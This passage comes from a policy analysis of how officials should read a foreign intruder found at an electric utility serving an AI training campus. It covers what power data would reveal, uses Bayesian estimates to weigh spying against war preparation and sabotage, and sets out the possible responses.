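| One 20-minute outage | 2.8 hours | 0.1% |
| One 6-hour outage | 8.5 hours | 0.4% |
| Twelve 6-hour outages, about one a week | 102 hours | 4.7% |
| Loss of the site's power for four months | About 2,900 hours | 133% |

If the company saved checkpoints only every eight hours, the six-hour outage would set the run back 12 hours, still under 0.6 percent of its length. For comparison, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites evidence that temperature changes over a day alter the speed of a large training run by 1 to 2 percent. Losing a single night would probably not change when the company released its model.

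A loss of several months would be far more serious. Large transformers are usually built to order, so a site that lost one and had no spare could wait a long time for full power. In the table's last case, the delay is longer than the run. The company could continue the run from its latest checkpoint at another site, but only if it had enough suitable chips there, and it would have to postpone the work those chips were already doing.

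Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking equipment for a one-gigawatt site cost about $26 billion. If the company writes that off evenly over five years, 8.5 idle hours cost about $5 million and four idle months about $1.7 billion. These figures exclude repairs and losses from falling behind competitors.

An intruder who could only cause brief outages would have little reason to use them against AI training. Delaying a rival's model by a third of a day would not justify keeping secret access for years at constant risk of discovery. Repeated outages would do more harm, but the victim would start looking for the cause after the first or second.

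Sites that run finished models for customers are a partial exception. An outage interrupts their service at once, and restoring a checkpoint can't make up for the hours users went without it. The company can send requests to other sites if it has spare capacity. If it doesn't, and a government or its armed forces rely on the service, an attacker might find a few hours' interruption during a crisis worthwhile.

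Otherwise, an intruder with such limited access more plausibly wants something else. It may be spying or trying to disrupt the grid and the customers around the site. It could also hope to damage equipment that takes months to replace, though that would need much more preparation. Or it may be collecting access in case it becomes useful.

### What a utility knows about the site

Outsiders can learn a lot about a large AI site without breaking in. Epoch AI estimates how much power a site's computers use by counting the cooling units in satellite photographs and measuring their fans to work out how much heat they can remove. It also reads permits for backup generators and gas turbines. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between about 700 and 1,400. Governments with their own satellites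 can presumably do at least as well, so a foothold would add little to their knowledge of a site's approximate size.

An intruder with access to the utility's meter data could learn more about how the company is using the site. The meter records how much power a building uses, while photographs show only how much it could use. If demand doubled over three months, the company would probably have switched on many new chips. If demand stayed well below capacity, chips might have arrived late or be sitting idle. The meter would be less informative at a site that generated much of its own power.

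The utility's planning files also cover future demand. In its May 2026 alert, NERC asks utilities to collect each computing site's expected minimum and maximum demand by season, its growth forecast, and how quickly its demand can rise or fall. It also asks them to collect the facility's purpose, such as traditional computing, AI training, inference (running a finished model) or cryptocurrency mining. A site with several uses may have to give a percentage for each.

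NERC wants this information so that engineers can predict how the grid will behave. But a utility that follows the advice will hold much of what a foreign intelligence service would otherwise have to piece together from photographs and permits, probably in one place. An intruder might find it in the utility's office network without needing access to the control room's systems. The utility's forecasts may also be more current than the company plans in public permits, because it needs up-to-date forecasts to supply the site.

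The same files would be useful for sabotage, because NERC also asks for the settings of backup and protective equipment. If an intruder copied the files, an investigator would have trouble telling which part the intruder wanted.

### Telling training from other work

Proposals for international agreements to limit AI training have led researchers to ask whether power readings can reveal what an AI site is doing. Inspectors would need to check that a site was following the rules without relying on its operator's word, and a power meter outside the operator's control is one possible tool. A spy with access to a utility's readings would have a similar problem in working out what the site was doing.

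Hourly power readings offer some clues about whether a data center is training models or running them for users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* explains that a large training run keeps thousands of chips working at or near full power for days or months, so its load over a day is steady, like a factory's. The load from inference varies with what users ask for. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard, Campos and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that chips in training reach their peak demand together, so an operator could safely attach only about 3 percent more training equipment to the same supply, compared with 21 percent more for inference.

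Such readings are a poor way to find AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, most of which may not be doing AI work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. As of April, it reported no known study of how often the method raises false alarms.

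This is less of a problem for a spy than for an inspector looking for hidden sites, because the location and owner of a gigawatt AI data center are usually public. The spy only has to work out whether the chips are training a model or serving users.

Much faster readings can answer that question, at least for a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because of the step in which the chip updates the model, which inference lacks. But the method needs a probe at the chip,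 which an intruder in a utility's computers wouldn't have.

Kimpson and colleagues studied what a meter could detect from a whole facility's power use. Large training runs proceed in steps of about a second. In each step, the chips calculate at high power, then draw roughly 30 percent less while they exchange results. Because thousands of chips do this together, the facility's demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference doesn't produce this rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

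The rhythm drifts when hardware slows down or heats up, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The researchers therefore used a technique from sonar. Their program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in every piece, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

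In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it detected only a third of the runs.

Most attempts to conceal training failed or slowed it severely. The best method varied the amount of work in each step. It hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but the program still detected 87 percent of these runs within a day. The operator also needed 93 percent more computing to train a small test model equally well.

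The simulations are encouraging but have not been confirmed with measurements from a real facility. The researchers based the training part of their model on published data but had to construct the inference part. Some kinds of inference, and other machines with a similar rhythm, can set off false alarms. Batteries could also smooth out the rhythm before it reached the meter, and companies may install them for that purpose anyway, because large swings in demand can cause problems for the grid.

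Concealment is less of a problem for a spy than for an inspector. An AI company that has signed no agreement usually has no reason to disguise its training from the local utility, so the 96 percent figure is the more relevant one. Data quality is the larger obstacle. Ordinary billing meters record far too slowly. The recording devices that NERC now recommends might be fast enough, but NERC leaves their speed to be set for each site, and the devices may keep detailed readings only when something goes wrong.

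### How much the readings would leave out

Even a good power record gives only a rough idea of how much computing a site has done. The energy a chip uses per calculation depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter can measure. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much work a dishonest operator could hide while keeping the energy total plausible.

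In the worst case, on Nvidia A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity for its declared type of work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden calculations in a simpler number format run up to twice as fast. One schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 percent. An inspector with much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work, could lower the 116 percent limit to about 6 percent.

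A spy would face less uncertainty if the company were honest, but would still have to guess the chips' efficiency. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, suggests that inspectors first sample a site's normal workloads to learn how each affects power and network activity. An intruder with access only to the utility would have no such sample.

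An intruder in a carrier's network could watch traffic in and out of a data center. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest monitoring the same traffic to reduce the risk that someone improperly moves a model. Even if the company encrypted the traffic, a very large transfer to sites that serve customers might indicate that a new model was ready.

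From this information, a foreign government could learn how fast an AI developer was expanding, whether a large training run was probably under way and roughly when it ended. It would not obtain the model or learn how well it worked. This is modest intelligence compared with Salt Typhoon's recordings of politicians' calls, and some of it would become public within months, but it is much more than a spy could have learned from Littleton's electricity use. So if intruders were found at a utility serving a large AI site, officials could not rule out spying as the purpose as easily as Haugh did for Volt Typhoon's victims.

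A spy might have a reason to enter the utility's operational technology (OT), because the fastest power readings probably come from equipment there. An intruder moving toward the OT could therefore be looking for a way to cut the power or for more detail about what the chips are doing.

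## How a foothold near an AI data center would be read

Suppose an American electric utility finds that an intruder has been signing in with an administrator's stolen password for eight months. The utility's largest customer is a campus where an AI company trains models. The intruder copied the password file and a few other documents and reached a server beside the control system, but never interrupted the power. The methods resemble Volt Typhoon's, and officials suspect China.

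The officials would probably start from their judgment that China was holding Volt Typhoon's access for disruption in a war. The same evidence would support that conclusion less well here, because a utility serving an AI campus has information worth stealing.

### The public record so far

No public report or official statement appears to describe a state intruder at a utility serving an AI data center. Some reports from 2026 come close. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a yearslong campaign that used hijacked internet-connected devices. According to court records, its targets included power companies and the Energy Department. Kapko reports that Volt Typhoon's more recent victims also included energy companies, but names no AI site among them.

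Officials have warned about infrastructure as a whole. In June, the acting head of CISA called major disruptions inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

The lack of a publicly known foothold near an AI data center is weak evidence that none has occurred, since most victims stay unnamed. A utility whose largest customer is an AI company would also have commercial reasons not to disclose one.

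### What the intruder might want

The intruder could be spying on the AI company through the utility's meter readings and load forecasts.

Alternatively, the intruder could be preparing for a war, and would have broken into the utility even if nobody had built the campus. A utility large enough to supply such a site probably also supplies factories, hospitals and perhaps a military base.

In the most alarming case, the intruder wants to be able to stop AI training at the data center and chose the utility for that reason. A few hours without power would do the company little harm, so the plan makes sense only if the intruder could keep the power off for weeks, for example by damaging large power transformers.

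The last candidate is crime. In October 2026 an intrusion disrupted billing and telephone service at a Colorado electric cooperative, and the ransomware group INC Ransom claimed to have stolen data and threatened further disruption, according to DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026). Eight months of silence makes ransomware unlikely, as it did for Volt Typhoon, so the calculation below leaves crime out.

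### Where the Volt Typhoon argument weakens

The official case that Volt Typhoon was planning disruption began with the premise that its victims had few secrets to steal. The imagined utility near an AI data center would have more, so small thefts and repeated visits there would be weaker evidence of planned disruption.

The theft of only a little data is poor evidence against spying when the valuable information is small. A year of hourly meter readings is 8,760 numbers, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. An intruder could also read the campus's current demand from a screen and copy nothing.

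Repeated visits are also easier to explain as spying, because a spy would have to return to learn whether demand had risen. Even movement toward the control system is weaker evidence of planned sabotage than it was at Littleton, because that system is a likely source of detailed power readings.

Spying is still an imperfect explanation, because a utility is an indirect source of information about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. If that is roughly right, an intelligence service would start with the developer's messages and turn to the developer's electricity supplier only for confirmation, or because the developer had become harder to hack. Someone who wanted to spoil a training run would also have more direct options. The paper lists corrupting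 the training data and disrupting the software that handles faulty chips.

### An illustrative calculation

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each piece of evidence should matter. The analyst first gives each possible purpose of the foothold a starting probability, called a prior. The analyst then multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the chance of seeing the evidence if that purpose were the true one, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

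All the numbers here are illustrative. The priors are 0.4 for spying, 0.5 for general war preparation and 0.1 for halting AI.

The first finding is that the intruder caused no outage and took little data. Suppose a spy would do this only 5 percent of the time, because spies normally take data. An intruder preparing for a general war might do it 40 percent of the time, and would otherwise take maps and procedures for the whole network. An intruder interested only in the campus might do it 60 percent of the time, because they would need only the plans of one or two substations.

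- Spying: 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02
- General preparation: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- Halting AI: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

The three products add up to 0.28. Dividing each by that total gives about 7 percent for spying, 71 percent for general preparation and 21 percent for halting AI.

Now suppose the government searches other utilities and finds the same intruder at several, all of which serve AI campuses. An intruder preparing for a general war would produce that pattern 10 percent of the time. A spy might produce it 30 percent of the time, since spies could also have reasons to enter utilities that serve defense factories. An intruder who wants to halt AI training would produce it 70 percent of the time.

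| Purpose | Prior | Likelihood of first finding | Probability after it | Likelihood of second finding | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on AI | 40% | 0.05 | 7% | 0.3 | 9% |
| General war preparation | 50% | 0.4 | 71% | 0.1 | 29% |
| Halting AI training | 10% | 0.6 | 21% | 0.7 | 62% |

The second finding nearly triples the probability of the worst reading. It hardly changes the probability that the intruder is preparing some kind of disruption, which is 93 percent after the first finding and 91 percent after both. But it does change the probable target, and therefore the probable timing. An intruder preparing for a war over Taiwan would most likely wait for the war, while one who wanted to stop an AI project might act in peacetime, when the project seemed close to success.

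The result depends heavily on the assumption that a spy would leave little trace of theft only 5 percent of the time, and the presence of an AI campus casts more doubt on that figure than on any other. If the figure were 20 percent, the probability of spying after the first finding would be 24 percent instead of 7. At 40 percent, the first finding would no longer help distinguish spying from general preparation, and after both findings spying would be the most likely purpose, at 44 percent, against 38 percent for halting AI.

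The same error about how spies behave would matter much less at a utility like Littleton, which had few secrets to steal, than near an AI campus. Suppose the prior at the utility was 10 percent for spying and 90 percent for general preparation, with no AI site to attack. Raising the likelihood that spies would behave this way from 5 to 20 percent would move the probability of spying only from about 1 to 5 percent.

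The likelihood for halting AI is also questionable, because an attacker who meant to destroy transformers might need to study them at length and take more than a few files. Halving that likelihood to 0.3 puts the probability of halting AI at 45 percent after both findings, about level with general preparation at 43 percent.

### Why the pattern matters more than one site

A single compromised utility is weak evidence of how the intruder chose it. Suppose one in five comparable utilities serves an AI campus. An intruder who ignored AI when choosing victims would still pick such a utility 20 percent of the time, so a single case could easily be chance. If that intruder entered five utilities, the probability that all five served AI campuses would be 1 in 3,125.

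The calculation uses a likelihood of 0.1 instead of a much smaller one because intruders do not pick victims at random. AI campuses cluster in regions with strong transmission lines, and utilities in one region may share a contractor or a model of firewall. An intruder who exploited one flaw in that firewall might enter five utilities that serve AI campuses without knowing that any of them did.

The way investigators search could also create the pattern. If the government checked only utilities that serve AI campuses, it could find the intruder only there. The second finding would then be equally likely whatever the intruder's purpose, and the probabilities would stay at 7, 71 and 21 percent. A useful search has to include similar utilities without AI customers, even though officials worried about AI would be tempted to check those with AI customers first. The records it relies on also have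 to be good enough to rule out intrusions, and often they aren't.

The known Volt Typhoon campaign would not produce the second finding. Its victims included a water utility and a town electricity company with no known AI site. If officials firmly tied the imagined foothold to that group, they would have reason to favor general preparation as the explanation, because the group is already known to have entered many places with no connection to AI.

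Analysts would also disagree about the priors, so the next table varies only those and keeps the original likelihoods. Each cell gives the probabilities of spying, general preparation and halting AI, in that order, rounded to whole percentages.

| Analyst's starting view | Priors | After the first finding | After both findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 / 50 / 10 | 7 / 71 / 21 | 9 / 29 / 62 |
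| Doubts that any state plans to halt AI | 45 / 54 / 1 | 9 / 88 / 2 | 21 / 66 / 13 |
| Takes sabotage of AI projects seriously | 30 / 40 / 30 | 4 / 45 / 51 | 3 / 11 / 86 |
| Suspects a group known for spying | 70 / 20 / 10 | 20 / 46 / 34 | 17 / 13 / 69 |

Two analysts who agreed on every fact could still differ on the probability of the worst reading, with one putting it at 13 percent and the other at 86 percent. The first analyst, who started at 1 percent, has raised the estimate a lot but still thinks general preparation is much more likely. It would help officials to work out why they disagree about whether China would want to stop American AI projects before they argue over the forensic details.

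The last row applies if the suspect is Salt Typhoon, which officials associate with stolen call records. Even then, with the original likelihoods, the two findings would outweigh a strong expectation of spying. An analyst should be suspicious of the 5 percent figure, because this result depends mostly on it.

### What would push officials toward the worst reading

The Volt Typhoon precedent would influence officials first, and they would see a new foothold that used the same techniques as another case of the same kind. This is partly reasonable, because past cases should inform their starting assumptions. But if they apply the conclusion about Volt Typhoon to an AI campus without asking again what a spy would want there, they will be more confident than the evidence allows.

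A recent case could make officials less inclined to give a Chinese intruder the benefit of the doubt. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported on December 4, 2026, that officials believed intruders had used an AI-powered hacking framework called ARTEX against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. The CIA and the FBI are classic espionage targets, however, so the case has little bearing on sabotage.

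#### The proposal to sabotage rivals' AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a motive for sabotage, the worst reading of such a foothold. It argues that a country close to building AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It describes MAIM as the default situation, but one that governments would have to maintain deliberately.

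The paper arranges the options as a ladder. Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on "nearby power plants" come next, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. A foothold at a utility could be preparation for a cyberattack on power plants.

For an official trying to interpret the foothold, the paper is evidence that serious people have thought of this use for it, but not that China has adopted the idea. The paper discusses what states in general would do and recommends that they improve their ability to attack AI projects. A Chinese official who found an American intruder near a Chinese data center could cite the same pages. The proposal justifies a prior above zero that the foothold is meant for halting AI, but to defend a prior of 30 percent, an analyst would need evidence about Chinese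 planning.

A secret foothold also fits the proposal imperfectly. Under the proposal, each side's readiness to sabotage is meant to be common knowledge, partly so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. An intruder who hides for eight months deters nobody in those months. The intruder might be preparing to carry out sabotage if deterrence failed, as a country advertises its army but keeps its war plans secret. But then the foothold would add to the risk of misreading that the proposal is meant to reduce.

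*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a similar arrangement would probably not last. The arrangement would be stable only while countries could clearly see each other's AI projects and sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but either could change. Security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to observe the projects and interfere with them.

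If rivals need to watch each other's projects before deciding whether to sabotage them, one foothold could serve both purposes. An intruder might monitor a data center's power use for a year to see whether a dangerous training run had begun, and cut the power only if it had. Spying and halting AI are separate rows in the calculation, but in this case they would be successive stages of one plan, so proof that the intruder had been collecting power data would not rule out sabotage.

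A little experimental evidence suggests that a rival's AI matters less to strategy than the proposal assumes. In early 2023, the Washington think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, varying how much they knew about a rival great power's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. But the games concerned AI already in use across a country's security agencies, not a project that might give one country control over all others. AI has also advanced so far since 2023 that the same players might now respond differently.

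#### The strikes on Gulf data centers

The attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf are firmer evidence that a government at war will target such sites. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two of them in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. Two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirates region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

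The strikes damaged buildings, interrupted the power supply inside the sites, and disrupted banking, payments and deliveries. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* states that Amazon's services in the affected regions were still disrupted on March 11. This disruption, caused by physical damage, lasted much longer than the Ukrainian blackouts.

Iran was already fighting when its drones hit Amazon's data centers. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the drones as part of a barrage against the Gulf states after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud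 but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

The strikes therefore give officials good reason to think that an enemy might attack an AI campus in wartime, especially a campus that runs models for the armed forces. They offer little evidence that an enemy would attack in peacetime to stop a model's training. Iran also didn't need a cyber foothold, because the sites were within range of its drones. China would find it harder and riskier to bomb a site in the American interior, so it might use access to the site's utility instead.

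An analyst who took the strikes into account should probably raise the prior for war preparation and stop treating the campus as entirely incidental to it. A war planner might want to target both the campus and the surrounding region without caring about the race to build better AI. The calculation uses three purposes and has no separate category for this one, which officials could easily mistake for a plan to halt training.

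### Evidence that governments would hold back

Wargames and surveys suggest that even leaders who assumed the worst about a foothold might respond with restraint. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested a situation somewhat like the discovery of a foothold. Their game had 580 players, about 71 percent of them American, in 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbor had seized part of its territory. In a second, more intense round, the neighbor invaded and considered using nuclear weapons.

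The researchers randomly gave each team one of four scenarios. In the first, the enemy had secret access to the systems that control the team's nuclear weapons and would probably succeed in disabling them. In the second, the team had such access to the enemy's systems. In the other two, both sides had access or neither did. If fear of an intruder leads to rash action, teams in the first scenario should have been the quickest to use nuclear weapons.

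No team used nuclear weapons in the first round. In the second, 21 percent of the teams that had access to the enemy's systems and no vulnerability of their own used them, as did 11 percent of the teams with both access and a vulnerability. No team without access did. Among players who had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first round and 48 percent in the second thought it had made them more restrained about nuclear use.

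The researchers concluded that the greater danger came from teams' overconfidence in their own access. In the second round, 82 percent of the teams with access and no vulnerability used their access to attack. More than 30 percent of the teams given no access still included such an attack in their plans. Vulnerable teams did take one worrying precaution by letting lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons.

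For the imagined utility, these results suggest that a panicked American response is less of a concern than China being tempted to use the foothold once a crisis began. The comparison is loose, however, because nuclear use is an extreme step that most players wanted to avoid, while a government could respond to a foothold in a power company in many less drastic ways. Players also faced no live opponent, so nobody could misread their moves.

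Surveys of the public have found something similar. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described one in Good Authority, a political science publication. Almost 1,100 Americans recruited online each read about an attack on critical infrastructure, and the method and damage varied from person to person. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent of those who read about a cyberattack would retaliate with airstrikes, compared with 55 percent for a conventional attack and 62 percent for a nuclear one.

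The reason for the difference is unclear, since research cited in *Responding to Uncertainty* found that people have similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism. Although the public is more cautious about responding to cyberattacks than to bombings, 42 percent is still a lot of support for bombing another country. In another experiment, *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave 2023) found that Americans support answering a cyberattack in kind.

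In a survey of 2,025 people, support for retaliation was also lower when the government was less sure who had carried out a cyberattack, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). One scenario might have 70 percent certainty that it was China, another 40 percent certainty that it was Britain. The researchers did not test doubt about the intruder's purpose, which is the main uncertainty at the imagined utility. Such doubt would probably also reduce support, but officials could remove it simply by telling the public that the purpose was sabotage.

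Respondents in all three surveys considered attacks that had already happened, so a foothold that had caused no harm would presumably produce less demand for retaliation. A foothold near an AI campus might raise the stakes again if leaders thought they could lose a decisive advantage, but none of the experiments included that possibility.

### Choosing a response

In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham describe four possible outcomes of discovering an intruder during a crisis. Leaders might fear an attack and strike first, or use the intrusion as an excuse for a fight they already wanted. They might dismiss the threat as bluster, or take it seriously but hold back because war would do too much harm. The outcome would depend only partly on whether leaders had interpreted the foothold correctly.

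Officials at the imagined utility could respond in four main ways, or combine them. Each has a different downside if they are wrong about the foothold's purpose.

| Response | Cost if the intruder was only spying | Cost if the intruder was preparing disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet removal | The cleanup, and a lost chance to watch the intruder | China pays no penalty and may keep footholds elsewhere |
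| Public disclosure | An accusation of war preparation that is hard to withdraw | The intruder changes methods before defenders find every site |
| Private warning | Later warnings carry less weight | China hides its access better, or concludes that the threat works |
| Retaliation | The United States escalates over something it does itself | Conflict may begin while other footholds remain open |

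Removing the intruder is worthwhile under every reading, so the main question is when to do it. At Littleton, federal officials watched the hackers for about a month before expelling them. Watching could be more valuable at a utility serving an AI campus, because it could help distinguish an intruder who keeps checking the meter from one who studies transformer protection. But if the intruder can already reach the controls, a mistake could do far more harm than a power loss in a small town. Officials could reduce the danger by first cutting the control system off from the office network and then watching only the access that remained, though an alert intruder might notice.

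Disclosing an intrusion helps other utilities look for the same techniques, and the government can do so without taking a position on the intruder's purpose. If it announced that China had prepared to attack American AI, and investigators later found that the intruder had only been collecting data on electricity use, officials would struggle to correct the public's impression, and other governments would be slower to believe the next accusation.

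A private warning does less harm if it turns out to be mistaken. American diplomats could object to any access to the utility's controls, whatever its purpose, and avoid arguing about intentions that China would deny. They would have to be careful about naming the campus, because an intruder who had entered the utility because of its other customers would learn that the United States considered the AI site especially valuable. Buchanan and Cunningham also found that the two countries had no crisis hotline specifically for cyber incidents and little prospect of official talks about them, so a warning might arrive late or reach the wrong people.

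Retaliation requires the most confidence in the reading and helps the least if that reading is wrong, but American policy has been moving toward it. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* describes a shift from restraint and threats toward more actively disrupting adversaries. The obvious response in kind would be to break into a utility that serves a Chinese AI site. China would then have to work out what that foothold was for, and it could point to *Superintelligence Strategy* as a published American argument for sabotage. Each government could take the other's response as proof of its original suspicion.

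In peacetime, officials would have weeks to search comparable utilities and learn whether the intruder had singled out AI campuses. That search would be much harder in a crisis over Taiwan. Officials would also be most likely to find a foothold then, because defenders look harder once they expect an attack. Expelling an intruder and checking for hidden ways back takes time that leaders might not think they had. The utility can shorten that delay by practicing beforehand how to disconnect its controls from outside networks and run the campus's substation by hand, so that it could stop the intruder from using the foothold before anyone had decided what it was for.
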